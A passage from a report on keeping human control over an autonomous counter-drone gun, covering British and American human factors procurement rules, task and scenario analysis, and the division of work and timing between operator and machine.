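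During acceptance, the supplier typically runs the tests and the ministry scrutinises them. The HFI Focus checks beforehand that each test will produce the right evidence, observes the test, and reviews whether the report describes it fairly. Nobody may close an entry in the register without the working group's agreement. However, the project team leader is responsible for accepting the weapon, and the HFI Focus can only advise. The design is mostly frozen by then, so if a gun misses its four-second requirement, the result is more likely to be a waiver or a training course than a new data link.

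The ministry expects service to be a much greater test than anything before it, and tells in-service teams to keep collecting feedback and updating the register. In discussing maintenance, it warns that the work crews actually do can differ from what people imagine and what procedures prescribe. Such differences also matter for control. If the gun's crews start leaving it in autonomous mode overnight because approving every shot is exhausting, they are no longer using it in the way the lawyers and testers examined.

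### The American process

The American rules are similar. The US defence department's Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition* (2022), makes programme managers responsible for this work across seven domains. These include habitability and the protection of the crew, but none matches the British organisational domain, so it is not obvious which one covers the question of who may stop the gun without permission. MIL-STD-46855A, a military standard from 2011, describes the human engineering work that contractors do in analysis, design and testing. It is roughly equivalent to the British process requirements, and it binds a supplier only if the contract invokes it.

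A programme can also report impressive technical progress without anyone knowing whether people can use the result. Human readiness levels address this problem. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published the scale in 2021 as a voluntary national standard. Its nine levels run from basic research on human performance to successful use in operations. They deliberately parallel the nine technology readiness levels that engineers already use, so a manager can see a mismatch between the two without reading a human factors report. If the gun is at technology readiness level 7 but human readiness level 3, the team has a prototype working in a realistic setting and a set of human-centred requirements, but users have not yet evaluated a prototype.

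Britain's system readiness levels have a similar effect because projects score HFI separately, as one of nine disciplines. Neither scale measures control, though. A high level shows that users have tried the weapon in realistic conditions. If the trials only counted destroyed drones, a gun whose operators never stopped a wrong shot could still score well.

In August 2025, the leadership of the US defence department ordered an end to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, through which a joint council had validated the armed services' requirements. The services now validate most of their own. A new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board selects the most pressing joint problems and matches them with money, partly from the Joint Acceleration Reserve. A Mission Engineering and Integration Activity brings in industry for early experiments. In November, the department announced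 a "Warfighting Acquisition System" that puts speed first, favours commercial products and gives portfolio executives more freedom to trade performance against time.

These orders affect human factors work, although they were not about it. The old joint process was slow, but it made sponsors consider training and personnel along with equipment. Each service now largely decides for itself whether to insist on that. An executive order of April 2025 had also told the department to cut its internal acquisition guidance, so a contractor cannot safely rely on Instruction 5000.95 without checking its current status. A clause that cites MIL-STD-46855A is more durable because it continues to bind the supplier even if the department's policy changes during the contract. For autonomous weapons that are not exempt, the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 are another chance to ask about operators.

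### What Britain adds for artificial intelligence

Neither JSP 912 nor Defence Standard 00-251 specifically addresses artificial intelligence, as the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges in a footnote to *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). JSP 936 makes the HFI process compulsory for military AI and adds several other duties.

The most useful of them for control is a compulsory analysis of function allocation, covering every mode and every level of autonomy. It must show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. It must also supply evidence for legal reviews, which gives lawyers a link to human factors work that JSP 912 lacks. The team must also identify everyone the system affects, including the targets of military action and civilians such as the one two kilometres away. For each agreed context of use, someone must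 set out where humans are involved and who is accountable. If the army moves the gun from an airfield to a town, it has to look at all of this again.

Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and every AI project must know who its officer is. The project team carries out an ethical risk assessment at the outset and repeats it when a material change affects the risk. The resulting rating determines who has to approve the project:

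| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The service, command or other top-level organisation, which may delegate |
| Major | A defence-level body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |

AI that contributes to kinetic effects, which includes the gun, gets special attention from the ministry's AI policy unit.

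The rating can be too low because it assumes that controls work. The UK Ministry of Defence bases approval on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all controls are in place and "working as intended". Suppose a team rates the danger that the gun shoots down a medical helicopter as severe. It then adds an operator with a veto, assumes that the veto works, and lowers the rating to moderate. The decision now stays within the service instead of going to the senior official. If the operator has only three seconds and a symbol on a map, the veto is nominal control, and its main effect has been to keep the project away from the people most likely to question it. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for the rating without the operator, and then for trial results that justify the difference between the two ratings.

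The detailed method for the assessment belongs in Part 2 of JSP 936, which the ministry intended to develop during 2024. *Supporting Resources*, part of an online training tool created with the ministry's research laboratory, describes it as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that is not available to the public. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the toolkit deals with the problem of the assumed veto. *The UK's AI Principles*, from the same training tool, recommends a "Five Question Primer" in its appendix as a starting point. Part 1 appeared unchanged in April 2026, when *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still showed version 1.1. The law firm Burges Salmon has described a further guide for defence projects, the AIPH, whose content on law, ethics and governance was still being developed at the time.

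JSP 936 is also partly an aspiration. Its cover note calls it the "aiming point or ideal end state" and lets projects that cannot yet comply plan a route to compliance. A year later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) said implementation was at a "formative stage". Seventeen organisations, from the Army to a steel forging company, had nominated senior officers, and more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. These findings are self-reported. The report describes the officers' role as "strategic and facilitative" and says they are not responsible for assuring individual systems, so appointing one is no evidence that anyone has checked whether the gun's operator can stop it. That check still depends on the project team and the HFI Focus.

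### Where control is made or lost

Boardman and McNeish compare three of the frameworks that map the points in a weapon's life at which people can influence what it does. One, which Britain submitted to the UN talks in 2020, is a semicircular diagram nicknamed "sunrise". Its inner layer shows six stages of the weapon's life, the next shows activities within each stage, and the outer one shows wider influences such as regulation and standards. The diagram shows that many people besides the operator contribute to control. It is less helpful for judging a particular weapon, because a large number of points of influence can look reassuring even when each is weak.

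The oversight framework of Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues is better suited to finding gaps. It is a grid whose rows are governance, the socio-technical layer of people and organisations, and engineering, and whose columns are the periods before, during and after deployment. Boardman and McNeish fill it with examples, such as legal review (governance, before deployment), operating procedures (socio-technical, during deployment) and retraining the software on collected data (engineering, after deployment). A team can fill in the grid for its own weapon and look for empty cells. For the gun, the cell for engineering after deployment may well be empty, because nobody has agreed who corrects the classifier after a mistake, or who pays for it.

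A NATO research group on human control, HFM-330, chose a cycle in which experience from operations feeds back into policy and design. Its stages are a convenient way to trace how the gun's crew could gain or lose control:

| Stage in NATO's cycle | What would give people control of the gun | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Law, policy, doctrine and culture | The ministry decides where and against what the gun may operate | The policy changes and nobody compares the fielded gun with it |
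| Design and development | Engineers keep the camera image and provide a fast stop command | The cheapest radar leaves six seconds for everything |
| Testing and evaluation | Operators have to stop wrong engagements in realistic raids | Testers count only the drones destroyed |
| Training, rehearsal and mission planning | The crew learns when the classifier fails, and the commander sets the sector and duration | The crew practises only raids that the gun handles well |
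| Mission execution | The operator watches and can cancel | Radio duties take up the operator's attention |
| Debrief | A near miss with a journalist's drone leads to a correction | The report stays in a database that the supplier never sees |

Boardman and McNeish think design and development is the stage that could affect human involvement the most. Carelessness in later stages can still completely waste a good design.

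Software that changes in service complicates this cycle. Each time the supplier retrains the classifier, the gun partly returns to the design stage, and the crew's knowledge of how it behaves may be out of date. JSP 936 requires programmes to involve users in testing after retraining, and to test old behaviours as well as new ones. Boardman and McNeish expect that some of this reassessment will have to happen quickly during an operation, which they consider challenging but necessary.

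### How the process fails

In JSP 912, the ministry acknowledges several weak points but gives no figures for how often they cause damage. The most basic is that the people who are supposed to start the work may have neither the time nor the knowledge for it. The HFI Focus in the front-line command is probably part-time and, if military, may leave the post before the contract is signed. The supplier's engineers should be eligible for registered membership of the professional body, so the less expert side writes requirements for the more expert side to interpret. An HFI Focus can call in specialists from elsewhere in the ministry or from a contractor, but first has to realise that help is needed. After acceptance, when software updates start to arrive, the in-service team may have no specialist at all.

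Tailoring is another weak point, partly because there are good reasons to do it. A new rifle sling doesn't need the same programme as an autonomous gun, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns that excessive demands produce "valueless reports" instead of useful analysis. Teams can drop very few of the core activities, but they can make most of them shallow. An afternoon workshop with no gun operators could still pass as an Early Human Factors Analysis. The HFI policy team has to agree to any tailoring, but JSP 912 says the team is "not resourced to assist beyond an initial consultation", so it has little time to check the details.

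Urgent purchases put pressure on every stage. If drones have just hit a base, its commander will want the gun in three months, with good reason, since delay also kills people. Speed has become an aim of ordinary procurement too. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, argues that recent British reforms have made buying faster without necessarily addressing the issues specific to AI. A three-month purchase leaves no time for some of the human factors work. The work most worth keeping is whatever helps the commander decide which limits to set. A few days of trials with the crew who will operate the gun would show how long a stop takes and how many drones they can follow, and the commander could restrict the sector and the hours accordingly. The restrictions need an expiry date so that the emergency arrangement does not become permanent.

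When a programme buys a finished commercial product, the product's designers have already made the most important decisions, probably with a different user in mind. JSP 912 calls for minimal modifications to such products because changes add cost and risk, and notes that the design data may not be available. The HFI process can then identify problems but do little to remove them, so the programme has to rely more on training, crew numbers and limits on use. JSP 936 requires teams that buy civil robotic and autonomous systems to identify how military conditions differ from those the designers assumed, and to test how the differences affect performance. For example, a classifier developed to keep hobby drones away from airports may never have encountered a drone whose operator was trying to make it look harmless.

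JSP 912 treats a system that a ministry assembles from many commercial parts as close to a new development, since nobody has combined the parts before, and calls for a corresponding amount of design work. The need for this work would be easy to miss with the gun. If the radar, camera, classifier and gun mount come from four companies, each may meet its own specification with a delay of a second or so. The operator experiences the total delay, which will not appear in any supplier's test report unless the project team has made somebody responsible for it.

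## Studying the operators, their tasks and their surroundings

A two-second delay in the gun's data link may be harmless, or it may remove the operator's last chance to stop a shot, depending on what the crew is doing at that moment. An engineer can't learn what the crew will be doing from the link's specification. In operator-context analysis, analysts therefore describe the context of use, which consists of the people who will use the weapon, their tasks, their equipment, the conditions they work in and the chain of command above them.

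### The example gun

The example gun is based at an invented military airfield in open country, and all the numbers for the gun and its site are illustrative. A civil flight path passes two kilometres north of the fence. Light aircraft fly along it most days, and medical helicopters sometimes cross it at low altitude. The market beyond the eastern fence takes place on Saturdays.

The crew consists of an operator, who watches the display and can stop the gun, and a crew commander, who talks to air traffic control and headquarters by radio and looks at the camera image between calls. They sit in a shelter 400 metres from the gun and control it through a data link. In manual mode, the gun fires only when the operator approves the shot. Supervised automatic mode is for raids that arrive too fast for the operator to approve each shot. The crew sets a sector and a duration, and the gun then engages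 anything in the sector that its software classifies as hostile, unless the operator cancels.

Fort Bliss, a real US Army base in Texas, has much in common with this site. It lies just north of El Paso's commercial airport, which serves about 100 flights a day, according to *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, the FAA abruptly closed the airspace over the city because the Pentagon planned to use a laser against drones there before the two agencies had reviewed the risk to civil flights. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said that border officers had already used the laser to shoot down a suspected cartel drone, which now appeared to have been a party balloon. The government blamed the closure on a real cartel drone, so the public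 account is still disputed.

### From descriptions to documents

Each step of the analysis should leave behind a product that somebody else needs:

| Step | Product | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Study earlier and comparable equipment | Baseline of known problems and good features | The workshop for the Early Human Factors Analysis |
| Describe the people | Target Audience Description | Bidders, trainers, personnel planners |
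| Describe the tasks | Task analysis report | Engineers who divide the work and design displays |
| Describe the equipment and physical surroundings | Workspace and environmental analyses | Designers of the shelter and console |
| Describe the information environment | List of sources, with their delays and failures | Designers of displays and data links |
| Describe the chain of command | Record of who may start, stop or restrict the gun | Commanders, lawyers, authors of procedures |
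| Combine the descriptions | Concept of Use, with scenarios | Requirement writers and testers |

Most of these products come from JSP 912. The list of information sources and the record of authority are additions for autonomous weapons.

The UK Ministry of Defence wants the Target Audience Description to cover users' physical, psychological and social characteristics, their training needs and their career paths. Most of these change slowly, but analysts of the gun also need to record turnover and fatigue. If each of the eight people who fill the gun's two seats stays for two years and needs six months of practice to judge the harder cases, on average two of them are still learning. Of the 28 possible pairs, 13 include at least one learner, and one consists of two learners. Whoever writes the rota can avoid pairing the two learners, but only if they notice the problem. Fatigue is harder to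 spot from the rota, because an operator who spent the day on guard duty starts the night shift tired even if the gun's own rota looks reasonable.

Analysts can learn much about the equipment and physical surroundings by visiting the site. For example, low sun may wash out the display when the shelter door is open, and two keys may be hard to tell apart through winter gloves. Analysts need to ask more questions to understand the information environment. For each source, such as the radar, the camera or the air traffic controller, they need to know what information reaches the crew, how late it arrives and how the crew would notice if it stopped.

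The El Paso incident illustrates why a general notice is not enough. The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon* says that border officials had told the FAA they would use the laser within a ten-day window, but reportedly fired it without informing the agency. The closure that followed forced medical evacuation flights to divert to an airport about 45 miles away. Similarly, if the only warning were a standing notice that the example gun is active between midnight and six, the crew would not know that a helicopter had taken off at three.

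The chain of command may also differ from the organisation chart. *Cognitive Work Analysis* (Naikar, 2011) describes a field study of American aircraft carriers, where a rigid formal hierarchy usually governed the work, but people at lower levels made critical decisions without approval from above during complex operations. For the gun, analysts should therefore ask crews of similar weapons who stops the firing in practice, and then ask the commander whether that person has the authority to do so.

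The crew's understanding of its orders also matters. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), several of them at the US Army's research laboratory, describe a "confirmation briefing" in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. They attribute a friendly-fire attack on US Marines at Nasiriyah in 2003 partly to relying on the radio without such face-to-face briefings. An operator who can restate the gun's sector but not the reason for its northern limit may see no harm in extending the sector when a drone slips past.

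### Steps and timing

Hierarchical task analysis breaks a goal into smaller goals until the analyst can see where people might fail. It dates from the 1960s, when its developers wanted to train people for steel and petrochemical plants. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) sets out seven steps. The analyst decides what the analysis is for, agrees the goals and measures of success with those involved, and chooses sources of information. Next the analyst drafts the breakdown, checks it with the same people, picks out the operations that matter most, and proposes explanations and remedies to test.

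The second step can cause arguments, and it is better to have them before anyone draws a diagram. For example, the base commander may define success as no drone reaching the runway, while the air traffic controller wants no rounds near an aircraft.

The basic unit is an operation, which has a goal, an input that sets it off, an action, and feedback that indicates success. A short version for the gun's operator might look like this:

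| Task | Input | Judgement | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take over the shift | The previous crew leaves | Do the limits still suit today's flights and the people nearby? | The display matches the written orders |
| 2. Choose the mode | Warning of a raid | Are there too many drones to approve one by one? | The new mode appears on the display |
| 3. Check each object | An alert | Is it a drone, is it hostile, and what else could it be? | Radar, camera and radio reports agree |
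| 4. Let the gun fire or cancel | The software marks an object as hostile | Could rounds or debris hit an aircraft or people on the ground? | The gun fires, or reports that it has stopped |
| 5. Check the result | Firing ends | Did the gun hit the right object, and is anyone hurt? | Camera image or a report from the ground |
| 6. Keep track of civil aircraft | Continuous | Is anything approaching the sector? | Air traffic control confirms |

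A plan specifies the order of the tasks. Tasks 3 to 5 are done in sequence for each object, the mode depends on a decision, and task 6 runs in parallel with everything else. Analysts can then assign a duration to each operation. Durations in a sequence add up. When two people work in parallel, the total is the slower person's time, but if one person has to do both jobs, the total approaches the sum. The gun's crew can therefore lose several seconds just because the crew commander is on the telephone, so any calculation of the operator's time should include these durations.

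The feedback column deserves particular attention because Annett thinks people commonly underestimate feedback problems. A light on the gun's console may show only that the stop command has left the shelter. An operator who takes it to mean that the gun has stopped will base the next action on a mistake.

Annett's military example is a team in a warship's operations room that protects a valuable ship, such as a troopship, from submarines. The team must look for new threats while it classifies the ones it has found. When a sonar contact might be a submarine, the team checks whether it could be a rock, a wreck or a pipeline. The officer of the watch plots the position on a chart, others check by radar and by eye, and everyone reports back. The analysis was meant to find the operations that depended most on teamwork, and instructors received a scoring system for them. The example gun needs a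 similar check with air traffic control, and a task list for the operator alone would omit the second person's part in that check.

The analyst also needs a rule for when to stop breaking tasks down. Annett's general rule is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by its cost is acceptably low. This saves effort but is a poor guide to rare harm. Suppose operators misread the ammunition counter in one raid in ten, at a cost of £2,000 in wasted rounds. The expected cost is £200 per raid. If the chance of shooting at a helicopter is one in a million and somebody prices the result at £100 million, the expected cost is £100, so the analyst would give the counter more attention. Both helicopter figures are also guesses. A team that cares about control should break down every operation that could lead to a wrong shot, however low its expected cost.

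### Cues and judgements

Judging whether something is hostile may be the hardest thing the operator does, but it takes up only one cell in the task list. Cognitive task analysis examines such judgements. Analysts typically interview experienced people about difficult incidents, asking what they noticed, what they expected and what would have changed their minds. MITRE's *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (2020) suggests that teams on projects of six to twelve months turn the answers into a decision requirements table before designing, listing the decisions, how people make them and which cues they need. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) identifies these requirements for anti-air warfare officers on an American cruiser, for use in designing training, interfaces and decision aids.

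Later US Navy research looked more closely at how such officers judge a threat, following two serious errors. In 1987, USS Stark failed to identify a real threat, and in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises studies of personnel with about three and a half years of air defence experience at sea. The researchers identified 18 cues, of which participants typically used 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The six cues given the most weight were the aircraft's origin, its response to an electronic identification request, intelligence reports, altitude, proximity to an airlane and radar signature.

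The participants seemed to begin with a hypothesis, such as "airliner", and compare the cues with it. A conflicting cue often changed their threat rating, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone switched to a different hypothesis. In about 36% of the cases with unexpected data, participants explained the data in a way that fit their first hypothesis. An operator of the example gun who starts with "drone" might similarly mistake a balloon's slow drift downwind for a drone saving its battery. If the first hypothesis comes from the gun's software, automation bias could make it even harder to abandon.

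Designers can use these findings to decide what to ask about, but they are not a specification for the gun. The weights reflect how often and how early officers used a cue, so they don't establish which cues best distinguish a threat from an airliner. The researchers also built an algorithm whose ratings correlated with those of 17 experienced participants at 0.71, accounting for about half the variation in their ratings. Even if the algorithm had matched the experts perfectly, it would have reproduced their mistakes. Several of the cues also transfer badly to small drones, which may not answer an identification request and may come from only a short distance away.

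Interviews can also miss cues that people use without knowing it. Annett recalls skilled operators who couldn't explain how they reached an important decision. An experiment that blocked different sources of information showed that they were relying on the sound of the machinery instead of the sight of the product. Crews of older guns may similarly listen for a drone's motor, and moving them to a closed shelter 400 metres away would remove that cue without any engineer intending it.

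### Constraints, for events nobody planned

Both methods work best when analysts can describe the task. Cognitive work analysis suits situations that they can't describe in advance, because it starts from the constraints on people's work. Naikar, of Australia's defence science organisation, defines these constraints as limits on behaviour that people must respect for the system to perform effectively. People can usually act in many acceptable ways within them.

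The five parts of the analysis cover the surroundings and purposes of the work, the necessary activities, the possible strategies, the organisation of people, and the abilities people need. For the gun, the first part would include where rounds can land, what the radar cannot detect behind the hangar, and the conflict between protecting the runway and keeping the flight path safe. If a hot-air balloon drifted over the fence during a raid, no procedure would cover it, but an operator who could see where rounds can land would have the information needed to decide which part of the sector to close.

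The method grew out of research in the 1960s at Risø, a Danish nuclear laboratory. Researchers there examined 29 accidents in the nuclear field and 100 in air transport, and attributed about three quarters of them to human error. The errors arose in unfamiliar situations that designers could not have anticipated. The researchers thought that in nearly every case the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system. This is a strong argument for showing operators that state, although such judgements are easier to make after an accident than during one. The argument is less convincing for a weapon that gives its operator only a few seconds. The gun's operator may have time to cancel but not to work out a new plan, so the crew has to do most of the adapting when it sets the limits.

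Naikar and her colleagues applied the method to the crew of a new Australian airborne early warning aircraft. They designed a team that could change its size, hierarchy and roles. One crew member serves as deputy when administrative duties threaten to overload the mission commander, and at other times can take on different work or act as a spare so that others can rest. The Royal Australian Air Force adopted the design. Naikar acknowledges that uses of this kind lack empirical evaluation and that the method is difficult to learn and to do well. The example gun has a crew of two and no spare, so the crew can rearrange little when one of them is exhausted, which might be a reason to ask for a third crew member.

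### Choosing the scenarios

A scenario turns the description of the context into a sequence of events. It specifies who is on shift, what appears in the sky, what breaks and what the right response would be. The Concept of Use describes how the armed forces will use the equipment in a range of such scenarios. A team could simply collect the most likely ones, which for the gun would involve a single hostile drone in daylight, a working link and a rested crew.

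A set of scenarios drawn at random from expected use will contain few in which the operator has to overrule the gun. Suppose a civil aircraft enters the danger area in one engagement out of a thousand. The chance that a set of 50 scenarios includes even one such aircraft is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. The gun could pass all 50 without its operators ever needing to stop it, so the test team would not learn whether the operators could do so.

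A better way to build the set is to go through the task list and write, for each judgement about firing, at least one scenario in which the right answer is to hold fire. The team can then go through the assumptions in its register and break them. This would produce scenarios such as these for the gun:

- The enemy jams the data link just after the gun starts to fire. Does the gun stop, and can the crew tell whether it has?
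- A medical helicopter leaves the flight path to avoid a storm and crosses the sector without calling. On the ground, the Saturday market has spread along the fence.
- Thirty drones arrive together, some of them decoys. At what number does the operator stop checking them individually?
- At four in the morning, after six quiet nights, the first alert is a journalist's drone.

These conditions also need to occur together. Jammed links, civilians nearby, a mass attack and a tired crew give 16 combinations if each is either present or absent. If each independently had a one in ten chance of occurring, all four would coincide once in 10,000 engagements. But an enemy who plans a mass attack will probably jam the link and choose an hour when the crew is tired, so the combination is more likely than that. A set full of hard cases greatly exaggerates how often control will fail in service. A team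 can use it to find where control breaks down, but somebody still has to estimate how often those conditions will occur.

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes an invented case in which a drone operator helps defend a position against armoured personnel carriers. She is experienced, but this is only her third time in the field with a drone that can finish an attack by itself. Its software can't tell friend from foe, because both sides use similar equipment, so she keeps the autonomous mode off while flying over her own troops. Then the video deteriorates, and she hears that another operator has lost the connection during a manual attack. After her teammate checks that friendly forces are far away, she switches the mode on and confirms a target. The picture disappears several hundred metres before the drone arrives. Her teammate, watching through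 another drone, reports that the attack has immobilised the vehicle.

The operator made the important judgements before the link failed, when she chose the target and the mode. After it failed, she could not abort the attack, and without her teammate she would not have known whether the drone was still flying towards the target. According to the working group, her workload and stress rise, and colleagues have to interrupt their work to help her find out what is happening. If the drone had hit friendly troops, she might have carried the guilt for life, so the group wants the organisation to share responsibility with her. The group also lists better awareness and a lighter workload among the technology's benefits, but these depend largely on feedback that she loses when the link fails.

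The case ends well, so it is a weak test of control. An analyst could keep everything up to the loss of video and change the next ten seconds, so that soldiers climb out of the vehicle to surrender or dust hides it from the drone's camera. The working group asks whether a drone that loses its target tries to find it again or looks for another. The operator needs the answer before she switches the mode on to fully understand what she is authorising.

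### Missing users and changing contexts

Nobody has operated the example gun, so analysts have no users to watch. They can instead study crews of earlier guns and project how the same tasks might work on the new one, as JSP 912 suggests. Annett adds that without performance data, the analyst should challenge the designer with "what if" questions. *Cognitive Task Analysis Methods in Envisioned Tactical Command Decision Making* (McGeorge, Kane and Muller, 2019) extended cognitive task analysis to future command work. The Australian crew study, *Designing Teams for First-of-a-Kind, Complex Systems*, also took place early in the system's development. It could rely on constraints because the aircraft's purposes and equipment were clearer than its routines.

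These substitutes share a weakness, which is that crews who have always approved each shot know a lot about recognising drones but may know little about supervising a gun that fires by itself for an hour. They may wrongly predict that they would check every alert. Annett treats proposed remedies as hypotheses that need testing, and a team should treat the crews' predictions the same way until people have tried a prototype.

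A good description can also go out of date soon after the weapon enters service. In El Paso, some of the analysis came late, after the laser had led the FAA to close Texas airspace twice in a month. The agency and the Pentagon then agreed on joint tests, as Ding (2026) reported in March in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*. By September, military officials were crediting a laser on the border with downing 11 drones in less than two weeks, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. In October, the government temporarily restricted unauthorised drone flights along the border (Lopez, 2026, *New temporary drone restriction set for U.S.-Mexico border*).

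If the reported 75% drop in hostile drones is real, it changes the operators' task as well as the threat. Suppose the example gun's radar picks up 40 hostile drones and 10 harmless objects a week, so that 80% of the objects are hostile. After the drop, there would be 10 of each, and only 50% would be hostile. An operator who still expects 80% would be too ready to let the gun fire. A ban on civilian drones would raise the percentage again by removing some of the harmless objects, but balloons and helicopters would remain.

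JSP 912 calls for regular updates to the Concept of Use and lists a major change in doctrine or policy, or new requirements, as typical reasons. A change in what flies near the site might not lead to any of these. The team could add its own triggers, such as a new flight schedule, a halving in the number of hostile drones per week, or a month in which more than two of the eight operators are new. Someone would have to track these, and the crew on shift is probably too busy to do it.

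## Dividing the work between people and machine

The gun's crew is too busy to track such changes, partly because of the tasks the gun's designers left to them. Function allocation means deciding which tasks people do, which the machine does and which they share. For the example gun, which defends an airfield next to a civil flight path, the hardest part is deciding who judges whether an object is hostile and how long that judgement may take.

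### From lists to dependencies

A 1951 report edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts listed the relative strengths of people and machines. According to the list, people were better at improvising and exercising judgement, and machines at reacting quickly and repeating routine tasks. A designer who followed it would let the gun's software track and aim, and leave the operator to judge what each object is.

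Dividing up tasks this way is a sensible start, but it creates new ones. Once the software aims the gun, somebody has to check that it is aiming at the right object, a job that appears in neither column of the list. Designers also tend to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, which often means watching for rare faults.

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks more finely, into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each stage, on a scale that runs from no help from the machine to a machine that acts without involving the person. In the gun's manual mode, the radar searches the sky by itself, the software labels each object, the operator approves or rejects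 the engagement, and the gun aims and fires by itself.

An operator who receives only the label "hostile" still performs the third stage but none of the second, and so has no basis for disagreeing with the label. A team that wants a real human decision at the third stage must also leave the operator some of the second stage, or at least supply the camera image.

Levels of automation describe who does a task, but not how people and machine help each other with it. Matthew Johnson and colleagues addressed this in *Coactive Design* (2014). For each task, the analyst records who could do it alone, how reliably, and who could help. The analyst then works out what each side needs to be able to observe, predict and direct in the other.

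The gun's software can classify a drone on its own but makes mistakes, some of which the operator can catch. To catch them, the operator has to see the software's confidence level, know the conditions in which it tends to fail, and be able to turn the camera. Each of these needs can become a requirement. The software could also help the operator by pointing the camera at an object before raising the alert, which would save several seconds.

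Some arrangements recur in many systems, so researchers collect them as reusable "team design patterns". *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023) describes one called mixed control, in which the machine does the routine work and the person takes over when they notice that a situation calls for a moral decision. This relies on the person noticing in time. The paper also considers having the machine recognise morally sensitive situations and leave those decisions to people. The gun's software could, for instance, hand over any object that resembles a helicopter. That would demand less of the operator's attention, but the software would not alert anyone to a helicopter it had confidently labelled as a drone.

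### A technical language for the UN talks

Meanwhile, diplomats were arguing about how much human control the law should require, mostly without this vocabulary. Canellas and Haga (2016), in *Lost in Translation*, blamed the UN talks' slow progress on the lack of a shared technical language and suggested borrowing one from cognitive systems engineering, which studies how people and machines work together in complex and dangerous settings. For example, Article 36 had asked for "adequate contextual information", while the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaigning group of academics, had asked for "full contextual and situational awareness", and it was hard to tell whether the two groups disagreed.

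Canellas and Haga explained the disagreement more clearly than the diplomats had in three years of meetings. They compared both definitions with the American classes of autonomous weapon by listing who performs each function. They found that either definition would have made every class illegal, because both required a human to control the engagement of targets and the American classes gave that function to the weapon.

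Canellas and Haga proposed judging weapons by five requirements from earlier research on function allocation. Each person or machine must be able to perform every function it receives, and all of them together. The teamwork must be reasonable, the division must suit the changing pace of the work, and designers must have chosen it deliberately. They also wanted regulators to look for mismatches between authority and responsibility. An airline crew, for example, is responsible for the safety of a flight even while the autopilot controls much of it. The gun has a similar mismatch if its operator must answer for shots the software started.

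The requirements concern performance, so a team with no human in it could meet them if it upheld the laws of war. This means they can't settle the objection that a machine should never decide to kill. Canellas and Haga knew of no simulations of people working with autonomous weapons, so in 2016 their case rested mainly on experience from other fields, such as aviation. But the requirement that a person be able to perform all assigned functions together is a useful test for the gun, and a designer can apply it with arithmetic.

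### The time budget

The operator's time is whatever remains after the drone's approach and the machine's own work:

operator's time = (detection range − last useful range) ÷ closing speed − machine time

Suppose the gun's radar detects a small drone 3,000 m away, approaching at 30 m/s, and the gun has to engage it before it comes within 600 m. The drone will reach that range in 80 seconds. The machine needs 15 seconds to confirm the track, classify the object, aim and pass commands over the data link, leaving 65 seconds for the operator. The operator takes a median of 35 seconds to look at the object, consult the crew commander and decide, but this rises to 60 seconds in the slowest 5% of cases.

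An operator can therefore handle one drone, but in a slow case has only five seconds to spare. Raising the radar's detection threshold would use up two of those seconds.

If four drones arrive together and the operator handles them in turn, the median times add up to 140 seconds. The operator finishes with the first drone 50 seconds after detection and with the second after 85, by which time all four have passed the 600 m line. At least half of such raids would take longer than 140 seconds. If the delays are independent, an operator would rarely be slow four times in a row, so four times the slow time, or 240 seconds, is too pessimistic. Assuming the times follow a typical skewed (lognormal) distribution, one raid in twenty would take longer than about 190 seconds. But tiredness or a confusing display slows every check, which would push that figure back towards 240.

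A faster drone leaves the operator less time. At 60 m/s, it covers the distance in 40 seconds instead of 80, but the machine still needs 15 seconds, so the operator's share falls from 65 seconds to 25. If check times follow the same distribution, the operator would finish only about one check in seven. To give the operator 60 seconds, the radar would have to detect the drone at 600 + 60 × (15 + 60) = 5,100 m.

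### What each choice costs

| Choice | Main cost | Judgement it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each engagement | Drones get through when time runs out | None, if the operator can finish each check |
| Supervise with a veto | The gun fires at unchecked objects when time runs out | The check on every object the operator does not reach |
| Bound the gun beforehand | Hostile drones outside the limits get through | The judgement about each object; the commander judges a category, an area and a period instead |
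| Add operators | Four people for each extra seat | None, but nobody may see the whole raid |
| Extend the detection range | A much stronger radar and more objects to check | None directly, but distant objects are harder to identify |

Identifying an object takes the operator the same 35 or 60 seconds under a veto as under approval, and the only difference is what happens if the time runs out. In the raid with four drones, the operator completes one check either way. The other three drones get through if the gun needs approval, whereas under a veto the gun may engage all three although nobody has checked them. The better choice depends on which mistake would be worse, and a commander could reasonably choose differently for a raid at night over empty fields and for one on a Saturday morning with people at the market.

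The operator also needs enough time to use the veto. A gun that fires as soon as it has classified the drone and aimed leaves almost no time, even if the drone is still two kilometres away. Designers can make the gun wait until the last useful moment, but then it has no time for a second burst if the first misses.

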